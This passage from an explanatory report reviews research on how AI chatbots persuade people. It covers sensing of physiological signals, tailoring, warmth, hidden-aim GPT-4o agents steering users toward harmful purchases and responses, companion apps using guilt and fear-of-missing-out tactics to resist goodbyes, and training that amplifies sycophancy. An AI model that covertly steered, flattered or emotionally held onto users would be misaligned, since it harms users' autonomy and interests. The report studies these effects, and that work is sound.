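A model might also respond to things the listener never says. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and talk to a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against opinions they had chosen. The headset measured heart rate and pupil size throughout. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these signals and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning it.

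Before participants knew about this, they rated the sensing chatbot at 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for the other version. Across the whole session, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the sensing chatbot on a scale from 1 to 7, which is about a tenth of the scale's length and over 20 times the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found from tailoring. But because the sample was only 24 people, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.06 and 1.07 points.

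The experiment also can't show that the signals made the difference, because the ordinary version lacked both the signals and the instruction to adapt. The instruction alone may have made the chatbot more assertive. Its replies contained a question 68% of the time with sensing on, compared with 92% without. In a preliminary test, independent judges seldom saw any adaptation to emotion unless the model had both the instruction and the data, so the signals seem to have changed what it wrote. That doesn't show it read anyone's feelings correctly. A future experiment could settle this by giving some participants a chatbot with the same instruction but another person's heartbeat data.

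Halfway through the session, the researchers told participants about the sensing. The difference in ratings then shrank to 0.33 points, which could be chance, but the effect on opinions did not clearly shrink. Since the disclosure always came at the midpoint, its effect can't be separated from that of growing used to the chatbot.

### Why has tailoring added so little?

Poor data may explain why personalization added little, an objection Teeny and Matz raised to Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment with written messages. Argyle and colleagues also allow that some hard-to-obtain fact about a person might work where the demographic and political data they used did not. The game with hidden values supports this explanation, since o3 did best when it had precise information about what the listener wanted.

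But poor data cannot be the whole explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues first gave the model each participant's own reasons for an opinion, which bear much more directly on the decision than age or party. This still added less than a point to the persuasive effect. None of their profiles included personality scores, so they did not test psychographics in the strict sense. A company that had to infer those scores from a person's writing would also make many mistakes.

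Personal information may also add little because a model can learn a participant's reasons during the conversation. The experiments may therefore be comparing a model that has the information at the start with one that gets it soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues found that opinions tended to shift more when replies addressed the user's own claims, though people who are open to persuasion may also be easier to answer. But this explanation doesn't account for Hackenburg and Margetts' finding that tailored written messages also failed to beat a general argument, since readers could not reply to them.

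Finally, a general case with enough claims in it may leave little for a profile to add. Suppose there are 40 possible claims in favour of a policy, and a given person would be moved by only three of them. A model that picks n claims at random will miss all three with probability

(40 − n)(39 − n)(38 − n) / (40 × 39 × 38).

With three claims, the chance of missing is 79%. With 12, about as many as the AI made when researchers slowed it down, it is 33%. With 25, about as many as GPT-4o made when told to use facts, it is 5%. Even a perfect profile can only remove that chance, so it becomes less useful the more claims the model makes.

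This reasoning implies that tailoring should help most in short messages, but Hackenburg and Margetts' results with 200-word arguments do not support this. However, they tailored the arguments using demographic and political facts, which may have been too crude to identify the right claim. Poor data is probably the best explanation for the written messages, but the other two explanations seem at least as important in long conversations.

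None of these experiments tested an AI that knew a person's values in detail but could say only a little, yet many sales happen under those conditions. Hanna asked for a packing list and is unlikely to read 25 facts about a sleep-tracking ring. The assistant has only a sentence or two to mention the ring, so using her values to choose what to say could be worth more to the shop than the political experiments suggest.

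## Does a warm, attentive manner make an AI more persuasive?

In experiments that last a single conversation, friendly wording changes what people think of an AI but has not reliably changed their opinions or choices. The travel shop's assistant sympathised with Hanna about her bad nights and asked what woke her before it mentioned the shop's sleep-tracking ring. If people buy more readily from someone they feel connected to, that exchange could do more to sell the ring than any fact about it, but the experiments give this idea little support.

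### What rapport consists of

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990), in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, divided rapport into mutual attention, positivity and coordination. They were describing face-to-face meetings, where people show rapport through eye contact, smiles and matching posture, whereas a text chatbot can show it only through wording.

| Component | Between two people | How a chatbot can imitate it |
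|---|---|---|
| Mutual attention | Each concentrates on what the other says and does | It reflects the user's point back in new words, or recalls a detail, such as Hanna's dread of Thursday |
| Positivity | Each shows the other friendliness and care | It validates feelings, for example by remarking that anyone would be worn out after weeks of bad sleep |
| Coordination | Their turns and movements fall into step | It matches the user's style, answering short, casual messages with short, casual replies |

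Language models do all this easily. A model's input normally includes the earlier messages in a conversation, so the model can return to a remark from twenty messages ago, and memory lets it do the same in later sessions. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal expected positivity to matter most when people first meet, and coordination to matter more once they know each other. Single-session experiments may therefore miss some of rapport's effects, including any attachment that grows over weeks.

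### How rapport could persuade

A warm manner might make an AI more persuasive by building trust. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a standard theory of persuasion from the 1980s, people sometimes weigh arguments carefully and sometimes rely on cues, such as whether the source seems trustworthy. If Hanna trusts the assistant, she may accept that the ring helps people sleep and not ask how it does.

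Rapport might also make people argue back less. When people argue back, they have to think of reasons for their own view, which strengthens it. Someone who feels understood may see less need to defend herself and so think of fewer reasons.

Finally, people may disclose more to a sympathetic listener, so a persuader can learn which objection to answer. What they disclose can also end a sale, as it did when Hanna said she had already given up on two gadgets.

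Warmth can backfire if it looks like a tactic. Wei and colleagues, who gave a chatbot people's heart-rate data, cite the persuasion knowledge model, which holds that people reinterpret an attempt at influence once they recognise the tactic behind it. For example, a compliment that would be pleasant from a friend makes people wary when it comes from someone selling a timeshare.

### What human canvassers achieved

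The best evidence that an attentive manner can change minds comes from deep canvassing, in which canvassers ask voters for their views, listen without judging and exchange personal stories. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, tested the method in Miami with 501 voters. Canvassers asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to compare it with what transgender people experience. A control group talked about recycling. The conversations lasted about ten minutes and reduced prejudice for at least three months.

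In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2020) reported three more field experiments, with 6,869 voters. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, canvassers who only gave arguments had no detectable effect. Canvassers who also exchanged stories without judging improved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be two points. AI conversations have produced much larger immediate shifts on policy questions, but most of those effects faded within months, and prejudice is probably harder to change.

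In canvassing, telling a story may persuade people more than listening to them attentively. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a Change?*, had canvassers talk to people by video and varied the storytelling and the listening separately. Hearing a story about an immigrant reduced prejudice. Attentive, non-judgemental listening made people think better of the canvasser but did not make the conversation more persuasive.

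That result may help explain why Hackenburg and colleagues' deep canvassing prompt worked less well than their basic one, since its instructions were mostly about listening. A chatbot also has no personal experiences to share, and inventing some would deceive the listener.

### Greetings, praise and emojis

AI persuaders often combine a pleasant manner with other advantages. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people found conversations with GPT-4 more pleasant than those with human persuaders, and GPT-4 agreed with them more often. It also made more arguments, wrote eight sentences for every two from a human, and gave practical help such as naming vegan brands. The humans were better at asking questions to learn about the other person. With so many differences, a comparison like this cannot show whether pleasantness contributed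 to persuasion.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, kept an AI assistant's arguments the same and varied its manner. The 407 British participants read about Harborview, an invented city that plans to build a flood barrier. Experts recommend setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned the assistant, which ran on GPT-5.4 and used prewritten arguments to suggest that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterward, they answered both questions again.

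The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the assistant. The warm versions opened by praising the question and added emojis. The tailored versions said they would explain the matter using the person's job, studies or hobbies, and then used analogies from that field. The table shows how many points participants' confidence in the experts fell, so a higher number means a more persuasive assistant.

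| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| General explanation | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Tailored explanation | 4.4 | 8.2 |

The plain assistant in the top left did best, with a score of 11.5. Adding warmth lowered its score by 7.5 points, and adding tailoring lowered it by 7.1. If these losses had added up, the warm, tailored assistant would have scored 11.5 − 7.5 − 7.1 = −3.1, meaning that confidence in the experts would have risen slightly. It scored 8.2, which is 11.3 points higher. Statisticians call this gap an interaction. It is positive because each feature did less harm when the other was present, but the combination still did not beat the plain assistant. The difference between those two could be chance, whereas the losses from adding only one feature probably were not (P of about 0.02 for each).

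Warmth had no clear effect when averaged over both kinds of explanation, so a researcher who mixed them might have concluded that it does nothing. A researcher who tested only general explanations would have concluded that warmth is harmful.

Yazan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the pattern. Judging a flood budget calls for accuracy, and emojis can make a writer seem less competent in formal settings. Praise and personal references may also have looked like attempts to persuade. Tailoring added about 21 words of background and analogy to each answer, all irrelevant to the budget, and irrelevant material can weaken relevant material. Length cannot explain the crossover, because tailoring added as many words to the warm answers as to the neutral ones. A better explanation may be that remarks about someone's hobbies seem natural from a chatty assistant but odd from a formal one.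 The researchers have not tested any of these explanations.

The assistant's manner made no detectable difference to participants' decisions. With each assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The experiment had no control group that skipped the conversation, so some participants might have switched anyway.

The study is also a limited test of rapport. Participants worked mainly through a list of questions that the researchers supplied, so they gave the assistant few thoughts or worries of their own to respond to. The warm versions used the same kind of greeting for everybody, and even the neutral ones scored 4.5 out of 7 for warmth. The added warmth that failed was superficial, and the assistant was already fairly friendly without it. An assistant that responded attentively to what each person said might have done better.

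### Appeals to emotion

Charity gives people more reason to feel something than a flood budget does. Caffier and colleagues note that persuading people to donate usually requires arousing emotions such as empathy or guilt. They cite a preprint in which people gave more after a personalised conversation with a chatbot than after one on an unrelated subject. That comparison shows that the personalised conversation raised donations, but not whether its emotional or personal content was responsible.

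In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) varied the chatbot's style directly, making it either emotional or rational, optimistic or pessimistic, and authoritative or submissive, which gave eight combinations. Each of 360 people spent about three minutes with a chatbot that was raising money for an invented wildlife charity, then decided how much of a notional €10 to give. Every chatbot began by asking about a charity the person had supported before, to establish a connection.

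Donations did not differ significantly between the eight chatbots. The researchers had expected emotional reasoning to raise more money than rational reasoning, but it made no detectable difference, and people rated the rational chatbots as more competent. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse afterwards, trusted it less and thought it less competent, yet they tended to give slightly more. This increase was of borderline statistical significance and accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations. In an earlier charity experiment from 2025, Genç and other colleagues had also found that a chatbot's attitude changed trust but not donations.

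The chatbot's randomly assigned style hardly affected donations. People who felt closer to the chatbot did give more, about €1 for each additional point of closeness, but the closeness may not have caused the larger gifts. Generous people may feel closer to everyone. The researchers also asked about closeness after people had decided what to give, so some may have explained their gift to themselves by deciding that they liked the chatbot. Only random assignment can rule out these explanations.

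### Liking, trusting and being moved

People can like how an AI talks without being willing to rely on it, and they can do both without changing their minds.

In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complicated situation in their lives and showed them a reply. Replies written by an AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans. However, people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI, regardless of who had written it. A company that wants its agent to make people feel heard therefore has a reason to hide that the agent is an AI. The study did not test whether feeling heard makes people easier to persuade.

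In the flood-barrier experiment, warm wording raised ratings of the assistant's warmth from 4.5 to 5.4 out of 7 but barely changed either kind of trust that Yazan and colleagues measured. Belief that the assistant was honest and unbiased fell by 0.07 points on a seven-point scale, and comfort in relying on it rose by 0.03.

To estimate how much of warmth's effect on persuasion came through trust, the researchers multiplied the change in each measure of trust by the difference in persuasion associated with a one-point increase in that measure. A one-point increase in belief in the assistant's honesty went with 3.5 points more persuasion, which gives −0.07 × 3.5, or about −0.2 points. A one-point increase in comfort went with 2.9 points less persuasion, which gives −0.1 points. The total is about −0.3 points, while the direct effect of warmth in the same analysis was about −7 points. A loss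 of trust is therefore probably not what made the warm assistant less persuasive. This estimate is rough because participants rated their trust after making up their minds.

The second figure has a surprising sign: among people who thought the assistant equally honest, those who felt more comfortable relying on it were persuaded less. Yazan and colleagues suggest that an assistant may seem warm but incompetent when people's comfort with relying on it exceeds their belief in its honesty. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation, and the result may not hold elsewhere.

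People can find an argument convincing without changing their minds. One participant told Wei and colleagues in an interview that the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but had not changed an opinion that was already very strong.

### A helpful manner with a hidden aim

An agent may only need to seem helpful for people to follow its advice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems. In one purchase, participants chose a fitness tracker for a user with a fixed budget. One of the four options suited the user. The others were a suspiciously cheap tracker that might not exist, one with expensive, needless features, and a low-priced one with an expensive subscription. The emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend, had one constructive response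 and three harmful ones, such as self-blame.

Participants rated the options before and after talking with one of three GPT-4o agents for at least ten turns. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden aim. Its prompt assigned 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, including charm and guilt trips.

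| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Called the agent helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the agent helpful, emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The first row comes from the paper's results section, but the abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with a hidden aim, a smaller but still large gap.

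People made harmful choices no more often when the agent had the tactics as well as the hidden aim, although many of the tactics were pleasant. In the emotional scenarios, the agent with the tactics tried to make the user feel good in 46% of its replies. The tactics may even have exposed its hidden aim. In the purchasing scenarios, 29% of the people who talked to it mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the agent that had only the hidden aim.

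This does not prove that charm is useless, because the second agent was also free to be charming, and its prompt told it to consider the user's emotions and vulnerabilities. All the agents knew the participants' personality scores, so the experiment cannot show what a profile adds. People may also take less care over an imaginary fitness tracker than over their own money. The main finding is that giving a general-purpose model a goal was enough for it to steer people badly, and most participants still found it helpful. The shop's system prompt gave Hanna's assistant such a goal.

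### Why argue with a machine?

People may lower their guard with an AI even when it does nothing to win them over. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. In fact, a language model wrote the replies in both cases and argued against each participant's initial opinion.

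People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. Tomaino suggests that people find winning an argument satisfying but see little point in trying if the other side cannot change its mind.

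Three further tests support this explanation. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. When participants read a one-way message instead, the AI label no longer gave it the same advantage. But Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, and the topic, when other people exercise, is one that few people care deeply about.

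The advantage did not appear with more serious beliefs. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports an experiment in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether people recognised it as an AI or thought it was a human expert. The two findings need not conflict, because an expert, unlike a fellow participant, may seem as unlikely to give way as a machine. The AI label also cannot easily explain AI's lead over champion debaters, since participants in that comparison saw no such label, although some may have guessed from the speed of the replies that they were talking to an AI.

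If Tomaino is right, the label "AI" is enough on its own to make people argue back less, which is one of the ways rapport is supposed to persuade. Some parts of a good listener's manner could even undo this effect. People enjoy talking to someone who concedes a point and seems open to changing their mind, but an assistant that seemed that way to Hanna might prompt her to argue.

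## What changes when people talk to the same AI for weeks?

In a four-week trial, people who talked to a friendly AI became more attached to it than people who talked to a distant one, even though its friendliness lost much of its appeal. Nobody yet knows whether that attachment makes people easier to persuade.

### Turning friendliness up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much an AI behaved like a friend. What they call a relationship-seeking AI jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have its own experiences, gradually tells the user more about itself and takes an interest in the user's life. A relationship-avoiding AI is formal and impersonal.

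A system prompt can ask for either manner, but users can talk a model out of it. Kirk and colleagues therefore used a steering vector, which changes the model's internal activity directly. An LLM passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every fragment of the text as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to those numbers at one layer while the model runs:

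h′ = h + λv.

Here h is the model's own list, v is the steering vector, and λ sets how much of v is added to h. At λ = 1 the researchers add the full vector and the model becomes friendlier, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 they subtract the vector and it becomes cold.

To find v, they took Llama 3.1 70B, a freely downloadable model from Meta, and about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a friendly reply with a distant one. They adjusted v, but not the model's own parameters, until adding v made the friendly reply more likely and the distant one less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner, models following a prompt shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

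The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier, meaning it was more likely to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. The model's average sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. Some of the attachment in the trials may therefore have formed because the model agreed with users.

### Liking it less, wanting it more

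In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of five settings of λ between −1 and 1, to personal topics or debates about British policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered questions again a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within either one.

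The table compares the settings above zero with those below zero in the four-week trial.

| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking AI compared with relationship-avoiding AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points higher |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher |
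| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 points higher |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 points higher |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |

The friendly AI's advantage in engagement over the distant one fell by 62%, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. The friendly AI's own rating fell by only about 3 points over the month, and the rest of the gap closed because people came to rate the distant AI more highly.

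Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues think something similar happened in their trial. Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all settings, and faster with relationship-seeking AI, while their feeling of being understood declined. At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. Of those who had talked to the AI for a month, 44% accepted. Their odds of accepting were about double those of participants who had a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-session group accepted.

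Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The effect was larger when the relationship-seeking AI discussed personal topics and the relationship-avoiding one discussed policy, with one more person showing the pattern for every 11.

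The evidence for dependency is suggestive at best. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI, and people may feel sad when something ends even if they don't depend on it. Individuals were sorted only by the direction of each change, however slight. The largest group, 45%, came to both like and want the AI more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

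Appeal, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, around λ = 0.5, and people found the most effusive version less attractive. Ordinary models have been moving towards that peak. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking, and the average rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 behaved like Llama at λ = 0.28. These scores are one AI's judgements, and they don't show whether the trend continued after 2025. They do suggest that people can encounter this behaviour without seeking out a companion app. A third of the trial's participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

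### Memory mattered less than repetition

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI. If Hanna went back to the travel shop's assistant every week, she might not grow fonder of it for remembering her bad nights. People did notice the memory. Asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose model had memory gave an average score of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. Memory also made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. People whose AI had no memory still found it more personalised when it was relationship-seeking, so a friendly manner could be mistaken for memory.

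A shorter trial at Google DeepMind had a similar result. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated contact than on either kind of personalisation. Personalisation did change how people shared information and sought advice, so memory may still be useful to a persuader even if it does not make people fonder of the AI.

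### Loneliness and well-being

Talking to an AI makes some people feel better. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier work by De Freitas in which AI companions relieved loneliness, largely because users felt heard. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, offers preliminary evidence that Flourish, a well-being chatbot, helped its users over a semester.

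Friendliness alone seems to do less. Kirk and colleagues found no difference after a month between users of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI in emotional health or in social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others. People felt better immediately after talking to the friendlier AI, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

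*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of ordinary chatbot use. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so a change of season or a holiday could explain both results.

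People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more. Most used it very little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day.

For the same amount of use, people in Fang and colleagues' trial who heard the expressive voice ended up less dependent than people who typed. This seems to contradict Kirk and colleagues, but the text conversations were also warm. About 47% of ChatGPT's text messages contained an empathetic response, compared with 43% in the expressive voice and 29% in the neutral one.

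Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also met more people in person. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced how lonely they said they were.

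About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result has little to do with attachment to a companion. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. A useful assistant can apparently displace human contact without being especially friendly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year, links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and because the study did not randomly assign people to use the app, cause and effect may run in both directions.

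### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues examined what six popular apps did when users tried to leave. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies.

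In five of the apps, 37% of the replies used at least one tactic that De Freitas and colleagues call emotional manipulation. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, used none of these tactics, and including it lowers the overall figure to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A human friend might say the same, so some definitions of manipulation would not cover all of these replies. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, or described it physically holding the user back.

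De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 US adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes. The software then prompted them to say goodbye, after which they could leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit the app, 0 to 100 |
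|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| A pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| A plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

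The hint, which plays on the fear of missing out, worked best because it made people curious. People also resented it less than any other tactic, so a company that watched only for complaints would have little reason to remove it. Some of the other replies kept people talking partly because people got angry and wanted to answer back, and enjoyment did not explain why anyone stayed.

Guilt did not explain it either, though people may need to know a companion for longer than 15 minutes before they feel guilty about leaving. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said their companions often expressed needs, which made them feel responsible for the AI's well-being. One woman's companion constantly asked her for reassurance that she loved it.

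The experiment exaggerates how far such tactics override a person's wishes, because the participants had not decided to leave. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. The hint evidently does not depend on a long relationship, but the comparison is weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

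### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that companions could be more persuasive than other chatbots because they may know their users intimately and their users become attached to them. This is plausible. Genç and colleagues found that people who felt closer to a charity's chatbot gave more, but the finding came from a single session, and the closeness may not have caused the giving.

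*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on romance scams, in which criminals build a relationship with someone online before asking for money. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two strangers. They thought both were people, but one was an LLM. On the last day, each stranger asked them to install a harmless app. The volunteers trusted the LLM more (P = 0.007), and 46% did as it asked, compared with 18% for the human.

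That is about ten people against four, so a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and the conversations were platonic. The LLM also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. Even if the gap is real, the experiment cannot show that trust caused it, because the two partners differed in many other ways. For example, the volunteers sent the LLM at least 70% of their messages.

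A longer test found that covert arguments from a familiar assistant barely changed people's opinions. In Velez and colleagues' experiment on universal basic income, 3,160 registered US voters first used the assistant for four weeks, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Eight weeks of covert arguments then moved one group's opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36, about ten times as much.

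The covert assistant had few chances to argue, mentioning basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in its group never encountered the subject. Even for people who did receive its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Its remarks on basic income were also brief, at a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open assistant. Still, people in the covert group were more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it.

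People who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who had not, but the difference could easily be chance (P = 0.38). Velez and colleagues did not measure attachment or test an unfamiliar assistant making the same covert remarks. People had the openly persuasive conversation with a separate chatbot inside a survey, so the experiment cannot show how persuasive the familiar assistant would have been if it had argued openly.

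| Study | Length of contact | Attachment | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Varied friendliness and measured attachment | Measured, but results not yet published |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Measured emotional dependence | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues | Twelve weeks | Measured trust only | Measured opinions on one policy |
| Gressel and colleagues | One week | Measured trust and connection | Measured response to one request |
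| De Freitas and colleagues | 5 or 15 minutes | Not measured | Measured staying after a goodbye |

A direct test would randomly give people a relationship-seeking or a relationship-avoiding AI for several weeks and check that one group had become more attached. Half of each group would then have a persuasive conversation with their AI, while the other half would talk to it about something unrelated. The AI would have to use the same arguments and manner with both groups, because a friendlier tone in that conversation could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of a relationship. Some people should also hear the arguments from an unfamiliar AI, to show whether attachment to one assistant makes people more receptive only to that assistant or to chatbots in general.

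Such a test has to be large because it compares two effects. Suppose attachment adds 5 points to the effect of persuasion on a 100-point scale, and opinions have a standard deviation of 25. For an 80% chance of detecting this, each of the four main groups needs about

4 × 2.8² × 25² / 5² ≈ 780 people,

or about 3,100 in all, before adding anyone who talks to an unfamiliar AI. If attachment adds only 2 points, the total is nearly 20,000.

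*Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations with 770 Italian adults in four waves, could show whether trust and persuasion rise together. Kirk and colleagues' trial could show more, because it assigned friendliness at random. Their participants also had weekly conversations with the AI about moral dilemmas and about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues have reserved those results for a separate paper.

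## Can training make an AI manipulative when nobody asked for it?

Yes, it can, at least in experiments. A model trained to win people's approval can learn to flatter or mislead them, because that sometimes earns a better rating than honest help. Researchers have shown a model singling out susceptible people only in tests with simulated users. Flattery has also reached real users, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because of it.

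The travel shop told its assistant to promote a sleep-tracking ring. Suppose the shop had given no such instruction and had just trained the assistant on customers' ratings. If tired customers like Hanna rated replies that blamed their jobs higher than ones that suggested seeing a doctor, the assistant would learn to blame the job.

### How approval becomes a training target

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer uses post-training to shape its behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence. The model first learns to imitate good example responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the training software makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals may measure whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users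 like it. To measure whether users like a response, developers often ask people to compare pairs of responses, and train a second model to predict which one people would prefer.

People can approve of a reply that doesn't serve their interests. They like to have their views confirmed, they cannot see everything the system did, and they usually rate a reply before they know how the advice turns out. Hanna, for example, would rate her packing list tonight, before she finds out on Friday what she forgot.

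Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training magnifies such a bias. In a simple case, a user states a false belief, and the reward model scores every reply that agrees with it d points higher than every reply that corrects it. Ideal training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(βd).

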